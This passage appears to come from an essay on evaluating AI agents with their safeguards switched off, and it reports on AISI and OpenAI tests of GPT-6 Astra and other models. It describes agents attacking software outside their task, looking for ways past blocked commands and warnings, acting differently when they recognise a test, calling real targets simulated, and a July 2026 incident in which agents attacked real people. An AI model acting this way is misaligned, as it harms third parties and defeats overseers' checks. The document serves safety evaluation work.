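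Tests at several levels of the bound can show a trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested AI agents under different limits on computing resources. Raising the limits changed both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A time limit can also change measured capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network in a median time of 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

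However, a trend can break just past the last level tested, as C's does above a cap of 16. The engineer could find that jump without risking a real motor by testing in simulation at 100 before she raises the real limit to 20. But a simulation is itself a hard bound, because the agent can use only the options its designers built in. If the simulated motor has no second input, the engineer can't learn from the test whether the controller would use one. The simulation is also likely to be least accurate above 10, where she has no measurements from the real motor to check it against.

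Gradual removal uses the real motor instead of the simulated one, and its consequences are real too. She can stop or go back after each stage, but she needs about 300 runs per stage to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 1% of runs. Phasing out a shield worked well in the grid tasks described earlier, but those agents were still learning, and a threshold like C's would not show up in the early stages.

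### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers of language models can get some of the missing evidence by switching off their filters for a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety testing, includes several tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. OpenAI ran them without its system-level safeguards in order to measure the model's own behaviour.

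In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. In one of these tests, OpenAI counted how often the agent tried to get round such a block. In another, the agent met a warning or an access error while doing office work. A third gave it an extremely hard hacking exercise, with an easier target nearby that was outside the task.

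AISI published its own result for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. The technical report is *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran each five times. In each scenario, the model had to solve a difficult security exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers counted the runs in which the model attacked outside software without being asked to. They had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, filters designed to detect and block such activity.

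Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives exact rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The table shows the first two beside OpenAI's results.

| Behaviour, with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning | 64% | 19% |
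| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attacked outside software in AISI's scenarios | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in all of OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. The last two rows come from hard security exercises, yet Astra's rate is zero in one and almost a third in the other. OpenAI cautions that the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and AISI's result supports that caution. An upper bound calculated from clean runs applies only to situations like the ones tested.

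Souly and colleagues report no runs with the classifiers on, and say only that the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The rate for the model as deployed could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 29% in these scenarios. Repeating the 500 runs with the classifiers on would narrow this range. If none ended in an attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack rate would be about 0.6%, and the number of blocked attempts would show how much of the reduction was due to the classifiers.

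The 29.2% also depends on other limits in the test. Each run ended after 200 turns, with some models still stuck on an early step, so Souly and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. Clearer instructions reduced the rate. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs, and in 4 of 49 after the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

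OpenAI did publish results with and without one restriction, a written policy telling the agent when to ask for the user's approval. In simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Results with the policy in place would not, on their own, have shown that Sol relied on it far more than Astra did. The policy is an instruction, not a hard bound, but the same comparison would work for a filter.

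### Two kinds of zero

Even with the filter off, a rate of zero can have causes other than restraint. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran AISI's scenarios on eight models, again with classifiers off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% and Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried.

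Järviniemi and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning in runs that stopped short of an attack. In Opus 5.5's runs, the reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In GPT-5.5's runs, it was mostly practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero therefore resembles a clean record under a hard bound, and the researchers suggest that models of this kind could attack more often where attacking is easier. Practical obstacles were also the main reason in the runs where Mythos 5 did not attack, so even its 60% attack rate might rise.

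This evidence relies on the reasons a model writes down, which may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. A model's answers to direct questions may also fail to match what it does. In simulated continuations of an earlier incident, Järviniemi and colleagues compared models' actions with their answers when questioned separately. Six of the seven models often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when its notes on the task included an instruction not to attack. Replacing the unfiltered runs with a questionnaire would have given a much more reassuring result.

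Other tests with safeguards off measure ability, which bears on the claim's fourth premise, that the agent can find and carry out the new option. In one, AISI told the models to take over the simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. These results show that the models could take over the network, but not whether they would do it unasked. The setting was also restricted, and the caveats from AISI that Help Net Security lists include that no security team was defending the network and that some of the usual Windows protections were off.

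### When a model recognises the test

All these inferences depend on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are then informative, and the upper bound on the agent's violation rate in use rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the runs give no upper bound.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that an agent that can tell testing from deployment may follow a different policy in each, and that a tester who sees only its behaviour in testing can't distinguish it from an agent that behaves well everywhere. More varied tests don't solve this if they all contain some cue that deployment lacks. Under certain assumptions, the amount of information about the setting that reaches the agent's decisions limits how much the two policies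 can differ. He therefore trained models to suppress that information. This reduced several failures that had been built into the models for the experiment, but he concludes that it can't guarantee their removal.

A change in an agent's limits can be a cue that it is no longer being tested. If testers always run the agent behind a filter and users run it without one, the missing filter may be enough for the agent to distinguish use from testing. Testing with the filter off removes this difference but can introduce others, because the test then usually has to take place in a simulation.

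Models already often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this, and because testing lasted three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

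The same problem affects comparisons between models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often and attacked far less often, in at most 1% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

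OpenAI tried to separate better behaviour from recognition of a test. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both Sol and Astra complete that step in simulation. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test in its reasoning, the difference was about 57%. Stated recognition therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result. Unstated recognition still might, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

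Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them for that reason and leave real ones alone. In 89% of Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. OpenAI's system card reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier version of AISI's test. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate in the later version was 29.2%. If disbelief were the main cause of the attacks, greater realism should reduce them, although other differences between the versions could have hidden such an effect.

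A model's statement that its surroundings are fake may also be an excuse or a mistake. Souly and colleagues describe a case in which Astra called a 64-character string synthetic because it supposedly had only 63 characters. In an incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people while describing them as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation.

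### The danger of testing without limits

One objection to these tests is that an agent without its filter may do real damage. In 2026, agents in several security tests, some of them misconfigured, tried to break into real systems outside the exercise and sometimes succeeded, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) and Help Net Security report.

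AISI's July incident happened during tests in which the models had live internet access and the classifiers were off. AISI says it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and that the public doesn't get the models in this form. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that AISI had not isolated the agents from the network. Given the network access and the lack of classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

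According to OpenAI, the task instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI had therefore removed one hard bound, the classifiers, and relied on an instruction to keep the agents inside the exercise.

A tester can remove the limit under study and keep a different hard bound around the whole test. Mathur reports that AISI did this in its later test on the simulated company network, where it disabled the safeguards but kept internet access off. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, other language models wrote the responses to the agent's commands, so no command reached a real system.

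Testers can also watch the agent and interrupt it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and evaluation, for risky actions. It also paused internal work that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Monitoring is weaker than isolation because a monitor has to detect a harmful action in time to stop it.

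A third reply is that skipping the test doesn't remove the danger. If a filter fails or a user gets round it, someone will see what the agent does without it, and a contained test is a safer place to find out. This argument is strong when people are likely to defeat the filter or the developer plans to relax it. It is much weaker when the limit will stay in place and is hard to get round, because the agent's behaviour without it may never matter.

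Containment also weakens the evidence. Mistakes in setting it up can change what a test measures. In the company network test, a faulty router setting gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Even when containment works, it removes some of the options the tester wants to know about. Because the internet was off, that test couldn't show whether the models would have left the exercise to attack real systems. The July tests did show this, but they harmed the people the models targeted.
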